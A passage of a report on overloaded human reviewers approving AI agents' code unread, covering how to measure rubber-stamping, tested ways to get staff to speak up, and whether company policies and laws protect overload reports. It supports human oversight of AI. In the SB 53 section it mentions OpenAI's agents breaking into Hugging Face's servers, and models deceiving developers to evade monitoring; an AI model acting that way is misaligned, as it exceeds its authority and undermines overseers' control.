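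The last step shows half the reviewers their team's results to test whether ignorance was keeping people quiet. If 5% of reviewers would normally report a problem in that month and 15% would after seeing the results, the researchers would need about 140 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But teammates influence each other, and a modest correlation of 0.1 within teams would raise the number to about 270 per half, so the study needs 600 people in all. Managers should see only company-wide figures until the month ends, because a team's members would have little left to report if managers already had their results.

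That delay could be dangerous. If reviewers of high-risk work are catching almost nothing, the researchers can't keep this to themselves for a month to see who speaks up. They and the company should agree beforehand on a minimum detection rate. If a queue falls below it, the researchers should immediately name the queue, but not the people working on it. In all other cases, they should publish no figures for groups smaller than about 30, since a manager could guess who is behind a result for a team of ten.

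Knowing about the planted faults may also make reviewers more careful than usual, so the study would probably overstate how well they normally check. Voluntary participation would add to the overstatement if the people who rubber-stamp most decline. Setting aside working time for the survey would help, because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to skip it. A company with only 60 reviewers could still use planted faults, but its forced-response estimate would have a margin of error of 19 percentage points, so it would do better to run the survey jointly with other companies.

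Researchers could first run a smaller experiment, hiring about 150 people for a paid reviewing shift and giving them more work than anyone could check properly. At the end, a supervisor would ask whether they had reviewed everything, and a researcher would then ask them privately whether they had been concerned. If two thirds had been, the researchers could estimate the share who hid it from the supervisor to within about ten percentage points. The design would match the plank experiment, with a review queue replacing the plank, although temporary staff have less to lose than employees do.

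The greatest threat to these measurements is a manager who uses the results to punish someone. Auditors who expected their firms to judge them by their recorded hours learned to record fewer. Reviewers who feared punishment could warn each other about planted faults and answer "no" whatever the die shows. If 40% of them always answered "no", the share of "yes" answers in the earlier example would fall from 40% to 24%, and the estimated rate of rubber-stamping from 35% to 11%. Management might think that discipline had worked, although nobody was reading any more carefully. A company can check for this by planting kinds of fault that reviewers haven't seen before. If reviewers admit to less rubber-stamping but catch no more of the new faults, they have probably become better at hiding it.

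## Which ways of getting staff to speak up have been tested, and did they work?

Researchers have tested several of the many ways to get staff to speak up, mostly in health care, where hospitals have long tried to get nurses and junior doctors to question their seniors. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with people who check AI systems, so what follows about AI reviewers is inference.

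### Teaching people to speak up

In the most careful trial of speaking-up training, 50 minutes of teaching made no detectable difference. For *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues recruited 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions between 2008 and 2011, and randomly assigned them to take a workshop before or after a simulated operation. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them a reason to object. The researchers watched the videos and found that the 35 anaesthetists who had already taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more often than the 36 who hadn't.

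The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a modest, useful one. Only a quarter of participants challenged the fellow anaesthetist, and training would have had to raise that rate to about 56% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Other trials had better results. *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Weiss and colleagues in which anaesthesia nurses and trainee doctors spoke up more after assertiveness training than after ordinary team training. Pian-Smith and colleagues also saw anaesthetists speak up more after a workshop much like Raemer's. But the researchers had told participants to expect chances to practise, and still got lower scores than they had hoped for.

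Reviews of research on getting staff to speak up are discouraging. Jones and colleagues examined 34 studies and judged most of the results inconclusive. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) found mixed results among 14 interventions. *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'* (Guraya, Ennab and colleagues, 2026) summarized several such reviews and called the gains "modest, uneven and difficult to sustain".

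### Saying you would and doing it

Many of the successes are changes in what people say about themselves. An earlier review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two training studies in which interns and residents spoke up more, and three in which more staff merely felt able to. After a course described by O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 78% of participants said they were better able to question people in authority. Jones and colleagues report that nurses in Iran rated communication as more open after empowerment workshops, but the nurses' answers about how often staff reported events did not change significantly.

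O'Connor and colleagues taught medical interns about speaking up and showed them videos of senior doctors recalling their own difficulties as interns. Afterwards the interns had a better attitude to challenging seniors but did no better in a simulated exercise. Jones and colleagues point out that the exercise involved breaking bad news to patients, which the training hadn't covered, so the result may not show that attitudes fail to carry over into behaviour.

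Some participants in the plank experiments were wrong about whether they had just spoken, which is a stronger reason to distrust self-reports. An AI company that trains its reviewers should therefore count the capacity reports they send afterwards rather than rely on their answers on a form about whether they feel confident.

Training is also poorly suited to the overloaded reviewer's problem. It mainly teaches people phrases for challenging someone, and a reviewer already knows how to say "We have too many changes." The hurdles Raemer's participants named most often included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and the reaction they expected. A code reviewer can't learn from a workshop whether the team still catches faults. Showing the team how many planted faults it missed would address that uncertainty more directly.

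### A few words from the person in charge

A senior person's manner can strongly affect whether juniors speak up, at least in the next few minutes. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students learned to burn tissue before cutting it and then assisted at a simulated keyhole operation. The surgeon told 28 of them, chosen at random, things like "Your opinion is important." He told the other 27 to do as he said and save their questions for next time. He later told every student to cut without burning first. In the encouraged group, 23 students (82%) questioned the order and did not cut, compared with eight (30%) in the discouraged group.

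The sample is small, so the true difference could be from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 would be large. Because no surgeon behaved neutrally, we can't tell how much of the difference came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. If most came from discouragement, a team lead would gain more by no longer saying "Just clear the queue" than by praising openness. The students also had an easier decision than an overloaded reviewer, because they saw one obvious error, made by somebody else, at a definite moment.

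The largest field experiment had a much smaller effect. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) studied about 1,000 teams at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis. For six weeks, emails encouraged one group of managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings about what mattered to each employee as a person, and a second group to hold them about whatever was blocking the employee's work. A third group was told only that the company was studying meeting habits.

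Psychological safety, averaged from two questions about the team, typically started at about 83 on a 100-point scale. It rose by 1.8 points in the group that discussed personal needs, and by 4.4 points among the third of teams that started with the lowest scores. Meetings about work obstacles had no clear effect overall. They helped teams that started with middling scores but did almost nothing for those that felt least safe. This is unfortunate for overseers, because a reviewer would most naturally mention the queue in a meeting about obstacles.

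Neither kind of meeting detectably changed agreement with the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences," which is about the company as a whole. For the personal-needs meetings, the data fit anything from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 2.1, so the effect may not have been zero. In a 2025 revision, Castro and colleagues add that the meetings worked particularly well for junior leaders and male-majority teams. A few emails cost almost nothing, so even a small gain is worthwhile. But the researchers measured how people felt, not how many problems managers heard about.

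### Asking for criticism and admitting to it

Managers can ask their teams for criticism, or they can share criticism they have already received. *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2021) tested both by randomly assigning leaders to one or the other. A year later, teams whose leaders had shared criticism reported more psychological safety, while asking for criticism had produced no lasting gain.

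This may be the most useful leadership finding for rubber-stamping, because reviewers who rubber-stamp are hiding their own conduct. A team lead could say, "My manager told me last month that I approved a change without opening the tests, and she was right." A reviewer who hears this learns that someone can admit to it without serious consequences, which a general invitation to speak up doesn't show. Still, the outcome measured was again how safe people felt, not whether they spoke up, and sharing a criticism of one's manner in meetings is easier than admitting to approving work without checking it.

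Asking directly can also put people under pressure. Wang, Guo and colleagues surveyed 346 employees and their leaders in mainland China for *How does managerial consultation backfire pertaining to employee voice pressure?* They found that being consulted could make employees feel pushed to say something, and warn that this may turn them into yes-men. "Which files did nobody open this week?" is harder to answer with a yes than "Are the reviews all right?"

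The best-known study of leaders' openness is older and can't show causes as clearly. *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) surveyed 3,149 crew members in a casual restaurant chain and followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Employees spoke up more when they saw their manager as open to ideas. Leadership behaviour explained an extra 6% of the differences in how much crew members spoke up, and an extra 2% among shift managers after accounting for how much each had spoken up before.

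Detert and Burris suggest that these figures may be near the low end, because restaurant workers can easily find another job nearby and so have less to fear. They also found that openness was more closely tied to speaking up among shift managers whose bosses rated them as good performers. An AI reviewer who checks carefully and falls behind may have the most to report but look like a poor performer, so a manager's openness may influence them less than it influences other reviewers.

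An open team lead may not be enough either. Interviewees in *Speaking up to higher-ups* cited leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss as a reason to think speaking up was risky or futile. Even if a team lead sincerely welcomes the news about unread files, the reviewers may still worry about the vice-president who promised the release date.

Jones and colleagues describe a programme of staff forums that failed at 7 of 25 sites because a leader refused to give up control of the agenda or suppressed criticism. In another programme, hospital teams held structured briefings and came to trust that nobody would embarrass or punish those who spoke, but they would not discuss any individual member's performance. A code-review team with the same habit could discuss the length of its queue every morning without anybody mentioning that approvals had become automatic.

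### Why better teams reported more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson compared drug errors on eight hospital units with survey data on how well each team worked. The better teams had higher recorded error rates, the opposite of what she expected. A second researcher, who didn't know these results, then visited the units and found large differences in how openly staff discussed mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably more willing to report errors, rather than making more of them. This led her to the idea of psychological safety as something a team shares.

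Suppose one team makes 50 errors in a month and reports 60% of them, while another makes 100 and reports 10%. Management sees 30 errors from the safer team and 10 from the more dangerous one. If it rewards teams for reporting fewer errors, it punishes the better team, and both teams will probably report less next month.

Eight units are too few to establish a general rule, and some of the units with high rates may really have made more mistakes. A company therefore can't treat every rise in reports as good news, but it can use planted faults to help interpret one. If capacity reports triple after a team lead starts admitting errors, and reviewers still catch the same share of planted faults, the reviewers have probably become more candid. If that share halves instead, at least part of the rise is bad news, although the company is still better off knowing.

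The same ambiguity affects some of the trials' measures of success. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a speaking-up course after which fewer near misses and serious events required a formal investigation, and they count this as objective evidence of improvement. But a hospital can investigate a near miss only if somebody reports it, so a fall could equally mean that staff were reporting less. In another programme, reports of unprofessional behaviour rose over three years, and the reviewers also treat this as a success. They may be right both times, but neither count alone is enough to show it.

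### Triggers that don't wait for a volunteer

Some hospitals have tried to make escalation depend less on staff having the courage to speak up. The MERIT trial, which Hillman and colleagues published in 2005, randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team that staff could call when a patient met fixed criteria, such as a very fast pulse. Meeting a criterion was reason enough to call, so staff no longer had to argue that a patient looked ill. Emergency calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in these hospitals, compared with 3.1 in the others.

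The fixed rule made staff much more likely to call the team, but they still called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive-care admissions was about the same in both groups of hospitals.

Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care organisation, later automated that step. Software at 19 of its hospitals calculated patients' risk from their records and alerted nurses at a remote centre, who contacted the ward when an alert seemed justified. Escobar and colleagues reported in 2020 that patients who set off an alert were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet switched the system on. The order in which hospitals adopted the system was not random, so other improvements may have contributed to the difference.

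The equivalent for AI oversight would be the maximum load that Reid and colleagues propose, enforced by a program. If the company with ten reviewers decided that a review should take at least six minutes on average, the program would hold the 601st change until the next day. No reviewer would have to notice the overload, decide when to report it or admit to anything. Judging by MERIT, a dashboard that turns red would be more accident-prone, because the reviewer would still have to decide whether to tell the boss.

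This trigger would miss reviewers who approve automatically on a quiet day, and work that nobody could judge however long they had. Managers under pressure could also lower the limit from six minutes to three, but they would have to do so openly, which would make the decision theirs instead of the reviewers'.

### Giving staff the authority to stop work

A lighter approach is to tell people exactly whom to contact and when. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* evaluated a simple matrix that gave nurses this information. The study concluded that the matrix helped staff escalate concerns quickly and that communication training alone was not enough. Some staff remained reluctant to speak up despite the hospital's strong stance against retaliation. The evidence comes from a voluntary survey, which the most reluctant people may not have answered.

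For decades, airlines have used crew resource management, which trains captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them. In 2006 Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 accounts of such training in aviation and other dangerous industries. They found that trainees generally liked it but that its effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and they could not establish whether it made operations safer. Airlines became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved. In some of the cockpit transcripts, crews ignored repeated warnings, which suggests that teaching people to speak up is not enough on its own. Aviation trains captains as well as junior crew, which gives it an advantage over a workshop that only reviewers attend.

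Car factories go further and let workers stop production. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. If the two can't fix it before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops. Pulling the cord is an ordinary part of the job, so it doesn't mark anyone as a troublemaker, and help comes within a minute or so, so workers can see that speaking up has an effect. In the 1980s Toyota and General Motors reopened a troubled Californian plant with this system and many of its former workers, and quality improved sharply. But the companies changed training, job security and management at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much the cord contributed.

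An AI company could let any reviewer pause the agents' submissions for an hour. Unlike a loose bolt in a factory, which is visible at once, overload can build up without any obvious moment to stop. The authority to pause submissions therefore works better together with a numerical limit.

Making one person responsible for raising problems has the least evidence. Jones and colleagues describe an exercise at one American medical school that required every student on clinical placement to speak up about one situation that needed correcting. All of them did, which no voluntary scheme achieves, but 86% found it difficult and 12 reported bad reactions. A duty to report also gives the person an excuse, since "I have to report this every Friday" is easier to say than "I thought you should know." *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) found that naming a safety lead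 helped teams of AI agents behave more like a single well-behaved agent, but it did not test people.

The table shows how each measure would probably affect an overloaded reviewer. These are judgements based on the evidence above, because no one has tested the measures on such reviewers.

| Measure | Fear | Futility | Must somebody choose to speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking-up training | Slightly less | Unchanged | Yes |
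| Encouragement from the team lead | Less, if senior managers agree | Unchanged unless the lead acts | Yes |
| Leader who shares criticism received | Less, especially about admitting careless approvals | Little change | Yes |
| Crew training that includes managers | Less | Less, if managers learn to respond | Yes |
| Clear escalation path | Slightly less | Less, if the contact has authority | Yes |
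| Authority to pause the agents | Less, once pauses are routine | Much less, because the pause takes effect at once | Yes |
| Named person with a duty to report | Less for everyone else | Little change | Yes, but only that person |
| Automatic limit that holds work | Almost none about reporting the load | Almost none | No |

### When management cannot add reviewers

A team lead whose ten reviewers face 1,600 changes a day can rarely hire the 70 more reviewers that proper review might take. If the lead invites concerns anyway, the reviewers soon learn that raising them changes nothing. In the speaking-up inequality, encouragement lowers the risk of punishment, but the chance that a report helps stays close to zero.

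The Center for Creative Leadership's *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2023) combines 133 accounts of speaking up with an experiment on 187 employees. Whether leaders acted on what they heard was critical to whether employees felt listened to, and leaders' responses also affected whether employees intended to speak up again. Managers who ask for views they don't mean to use may do worse than managers who never ask. An article in *strategy+business* describes research at a Dutch health-care company on this practice, called "pseudo voice", which can lead employees to stop offering input and to clash with colleagues.

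Executive walk-rounds, in which senior managers visit hospital wards to hear staff concerns and are supposed to see that someone deals with them, have had mixed results. Jones and colleagues describe one programme, followed for six years, in which the share of participants saying they now reported more incidents rose from 30% to 90.5%. The hospital resolved 96% of the issues they raised, and 73% of the issues had not come up through incident reports or other methods. The study had no comparison group, and some of its results are self-reported. Elsewhere, executives responded badly, and staff said that this lack of respect undermined safety. In one British study, the visits turned into inspections.

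Managers who can't change anything may also stop asking. Four studies in *Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees* support the idea that managers invite suggestions more when they feel able to make changes and are thinking about the long term. A team lead with no budget and a release due on Friday has little reason to ask. Reviewers then see the lead's silence as indifference, even if the lead is embarrassed to have nothing to offer.

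Some would answer that a report is useful even when no new reviewers will arrive, because management can slow the agents, stop promising customers that a person examines every change, or decide officially which changes get a proper review. Suppose 100 of the 1,600 changes a day are risky and one in ten of those is faulty, while one in 200 of the others is faulty. That makes 17.5 faults a day on average. If hurried reviews catch 15% of these, the team finds fewer than three. Suppose management learns of this and has the reviewers spend 18 minutes on each of 200 changes, including all the risky ones. If those reviews catch 80% of the faults in the changes they cover, the same ten people find more than eight faults, about three times as many, though 1,400 changes now openly go in unread.

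This argument is sound for the company's interest, provided the warning reaches someone who can act on it. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) links the effect of speaking up on a unit's performance to who receives the message, so a report to a team lead without a budget should probably also reach someone who can pause the agents.

But the argument doesn't give the reviewer a reason to warn a second time if the first warning seemed to be ignored. A manager who can't hire can make a second warning more likely by promising something smaller and doing it, such as holding low-priority changes within a day of any report. How the manager describes the problem may also matter. Guraya and colleagues note that health workers may speak readily about danger to patients while saying nothing about their own working conditions. Asking "What could reach a customer unchecked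 this week?" may therefore bring more answers than "Is anyone struggling with the workload?", even though the honest answer to both is the same.

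## Do the reporting channels open to AI staff cover an overloaded reviewer?

When a team lead can't slow the agents down or hire anyone, an overloaded reviewer needs someone else to tell. The leading AI companies have formal channels for raising concerns, and several laws protect people who use them. Most of these channels exist for whistleblowing, but a reviewer who reports having too much work to oversee the agents isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

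Suppose one of the ten reviewers who face 1,600 changes a day wants to report that the team approves agents' work it can no longer check. Nobody has clearly broken a rule, and nothing has gone wrong yet. The reviewer may work for the company or for a contractor. A reporting channel covers this case only if it accepts reports that allege no breach and the company or the law protects the reviewer from retaliation.

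### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI (2026) issued a much longer version of its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026. It has a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any good-faith concern that the company's AI could pose a risk of harm to customers, other people or society. The examples include gaps in launch processes and weaknesses in monitoring, which can exist even when no rule has been broken. An overloaded review team fits this category if a fault in the work it approves could harm someone.

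OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns in the normal course of work, but they can go to its Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. The Integrity Line takes anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who the reporter is. Compliance then consults specialists to check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It can escalate the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board.

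This procedure suits a team whose managers don't know about the problem, because managers who have never heard that nobody opens the test files can't have made an informed decision. But if they know and have accepted the risk, as Cigna's managers had, Compliance may conclude that this was a business decision and not pursue it.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more formally than safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended, and it doesn't consider the review a formal investigation.

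The policy forbids retaliation but doesn't count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. A reviewer who admits to 9,600 careless approvals is therefore protected for speaking up, but not clearly protected from being disciplined for the approvals. OpenAI also counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so a reviewer who knowingly skipped a required check might be reporting their own misconduct.

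Contractors may use the same channels, since the policy applies to the "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. In a footnote, OpenAI asks them to go to their own employer first if a concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. The footnote is in the part on misconduct, but a cautious contractor could easily take it to apply to all concerns. Their employer may be paid by the number of items they check, which would make it a poor first place to report that they can't check every item.

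*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a preliminary assessment by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises whistleblowers and campaigns on their behalf. AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and finds that it at least partly meets eight of its 13 recommendations. It criticises the lack of any appeal, the unclear independence of the Compliance team, and the doubt over whether staff could enforce the no-retaliation promise in court. AIWI also praises the two-day and 30-day deadlines but doesn't mention that they appear only under misconduct. This limit matters more for an overloaded reviewer than most of the gaps AIWI lists.

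### Anthropic's channels

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for the company's employees: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

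The forum is the natural place to report a lack of capacity, because a reviewer can make a suggestion there without alleging anything. But Anthropic describes only the channel for violations as anonymous. A reviewer willing to post "we need a limit on submissions" under their own name may not want to post "I stopped reading the tests in June".

The channel for reporting violations has more safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, lets staff choose who receives a report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, to protect the reporter from retaliation and to update its board every quarter.

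A reviewer can use this channel only to report a possible breach of the policy. The best argument that overload qualifies rests on Anthropic's Risk Reports, which describe the safeguards it has in place. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with those descriptions or to track and report noteworthy deviations. If a Risk Report describes people checking agents' code, and those people have stopped reading it, Anthropic's practice has departed from the description. But this is a breach only if Anthropic fails to track and report the change, and it can hardly do so until someone tells it about the change.

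Whether letting code changes through unread breaks a promise depends largely on the wording of each Risk Report. In one of them, Anthropic lists the monitoring of pull requests among its safeguards, but automated monitoring could satisfy that description without any human reader. The Responsible Scaling Policy mentions code review as part of a strong case that AI systems won't carry out sabotage, but it does so in a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The Claude Code team openly requires no human approval for some changes, so letting those through unread would break no promise.

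A reviewer could also point out that the Responsible Scaling Officer has to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to implementing the policy. This argument helps someone who tests models for dangerous abilities more than someone who reviews changes to a billing page.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its procedure for reporting non-compliance and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. A reviewer could use this to ask whether an overloaded queue counts, which is much easier than making an allegation. It is less clear how the policy applies to contractors. AIWI reviewed the earlier version, from December 2025, and could not tell how far it covered research partners and the extended workforce.

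### Companies that publish less

The table compares OpenAI's route for safety concerns with Anthropic's channel for violations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a report that alleges no breach | Yes | No, but employees can ask whether something is a breach |
| Who receives it | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Contractors | Included | Unclear |
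| Published figures on reports and outcomes | None | None |

Outsiders can't fill in such a table for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. According to AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies*, these companies disclose that they have a whistleblowing policy but don't publish it in full. xAI confirmed in its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its policy is not public.

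The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, also scored the policies in November 2025, using public documents and information from the companies. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google DeepMind an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The OpenAI and Anthropic scores predate those companies' 2026 policy revisions. DeepMind's policy may therefore be as good as the published ones, but a contractor without access to the company's internal network would have trouble finding out.

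Contractors can have fewer rights even where a policy covers them. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that contractors and former employees had fewer reporting channels and less protection from retaliation than current employees.

None of the six companies that AIWI examined publishes what happens to the reports it receives, so a reviewer who suspects that reporting is futile has no published outcomes to check that suspicion against. Other companies do publish this information, including 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites.

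AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders at AI companies and found that many didn't know or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" from using official channels. Milliken and colleagues heard the same concern from employees who feared a bad reputation more than formal punishment. But AIWI doesn't say how many people it asked, and insiders who talk to a whistleblowing charity may trust their employers less than their colleagues do.

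### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Someone who reads alerts about agents' behaviour probably qualifies. An engineer who reviews ordinary code might not, and a contractor's worker almost certainly doesn't. A bill that the governor vetoed a year earlier had defined employees more broadly, according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* in the AI publication Transformer.

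A covered employee is protected when telling a manager, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". A catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

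The words about oversight look promising for this reviewer, since approvals that nobody reads are hardly meaningful oversight. To use them, the reviewer would have to argue as follows:

1. Agents' changes go in without a real check.
2. An agent could therefore carry out a cyberattack that no person had meaningfully supervised.
3. The chance of this is foreseeable and material.
4. The attack could injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion.

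The second step no longer sounds far-fetched after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. The fourth step is the hardest. A reviewer might manage it if the code controls what agents can reach on the internet, but could not if the code is for a billing page.

Employees can also report that the company has violated SB 53 itself. Under the law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If the framework promises that people check agents' work and they no longer do, an employee who reports that reviewers are overloaded is also reporting a possible violation. The employee doesn't have to be "covered" by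 SB 53's own whistleblower provisions, because California's general whistleblower law already protects people who report violations. All employees can most likely use the company's anonymous channel for such reports too, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

Whether the channels cover an overloaded reviewer also depends on exactly what the company promised. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full assessment of its frontier models' risks at least once a year, and anyone could tell whether a year had passed without one. Few reviewers could say as confidently when a review has become too hurried to count as one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be the relevant document, because the company handles SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance framework.

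The law excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A reviewer's written warning weakens that excuse, because managers who have read it can't easily keep saying that people check everything. This gives the company a legal reason to act on the warning, but it may also make some managers wish the reviewer hadn't put it in writing.

Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and a good-faith belief in the danger or violation is enough to use this channel. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but withhold each report from any officer or director accused in it. AIWI found that OpenAI does not promise the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing in its policy, although it may do both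 in practice.

Anonymous reporting also protects members of a small review team less than it protects staff in a large department. A report that describes which files nobody opens probably came from one of ten people.

The law makes it easier for a covered employee to win in court if the company dismisses them. The employee need only show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. It might argue that the reviewer had approved thousands of changes without reading them, but that would be hard to sustain if all ten reviewers had done the same and only the one who reported was dismissed.

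### The EU's AI Act

The Act deals with overseers more directly than SB 53 does. It sets design rules for makers of high-risk systems, and it also requires companies that use those systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A recruiter who has to sign off more automatic rankings than anyone can read could argue that the employer has failed to provide that support.

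The code reviewer can't make the same argument, because writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit and education. A reviewer at a company that develops very capable models would instead have to argue that the queue affects the company's separate duty to manage systemic risks.

The Act's duties may also not yet bind the recruiter's employer. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

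People who report breaches of the Act have been protected since August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. This protection extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which covers a wide range of people. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy protects people including contractors, subcontractors, job applicants, former employees and volunteers. It also covers good-faith reports of potential breaches, even when it is unclear how the law applies. But the report must still concern a law that the company may have broken, and the fact that ten people can't read 1,600 changes doesn't meet that requirement by itself.

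The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online tool for confidential reports in late 2025. Staff in the United States could use it too, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that some might prefer it if California lacks comparable expertise. California's Attorney General has said that the Attorney General's office is hiring an AI expert. Staff who report to the EU from the United States can't count on European law to protect their jobs.

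### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties apply to the company, and an overloaded review queue does not count as a critical safety incident.

The state's general whistleblower law may be more useful to this reviewer. It protects employees, and some independent contractors, who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The activity doesn't have to be illegal or threaten 50 lives.

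Illinois also has a general law of this kind. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) quotes the law's test, a good-faith belief that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The institute cites this law and a federal law that protects railway workers who report a hazardous condition to argue that AI laws should protect reports of risk as well as violations. The railway law comes closest to what an overloaded reviewer needs, because a worker can report the condition without blaming anyone.

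The newer Illinois law on frontier AI, SB 315, may help in another way, by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A reviewer who would never call a hotline may well answer an auditor who asks how long a review takes.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees. It would also cover a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, a description that fits a manager ignoring repeated warnings about overload. Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, when AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy, and Transformer had written that new federal protections were unlikely in the short term.

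### Covered, arguable or uncovered

| Channel | Employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's route for safety concerns | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's forum for safety suggestions | Covered, but apparently not anonymous | Unclear |
| Anthropic's channel for violations | Arguable, depending on its Risk Reports | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Outsiders can't tell | Outsiders can't tell |
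| SB 53, as a catastrophic danger | Arguable for monitoring staff, uncovered for most code reviewers | Uncovered |
| SB 53, as a broken promise | Arguable, depending on the company's framework | Uncovered |
| EU AI Act | Uncovered for most code review, arguable for high-risk uses once the duties apply | Same as for employees |
| General laws in New York and Illinois | Arguable if the reviewer can name a specific danger | Arguable in New York |

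Only company policies clearly cover a report that reviewers are overloaded, and a company can change its policy at any time. To get firmer legal protection, the reviewer usually has to report a violation or a danger instead. A reviewer describing the same team on the same day might truthfully complain about workload ("We have 1,600 changes and ten reviewers"), allege a violation ("Our published framework promises human review, and nobody does it"), or allege a danger ("An agent could get an attack past us").

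The law therefore gives more protection to the more accusing versions of the report, which reviewers are likely to find hardest to make. A reviewer who doesn't want to accuse anyone may send the mildest version without knowing that it carries the least protection. Companies could close much of this gap themselves by explicitly allowing staff to report that they can no longer carry out a required check in the time they have.

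### Why companies want to hear first

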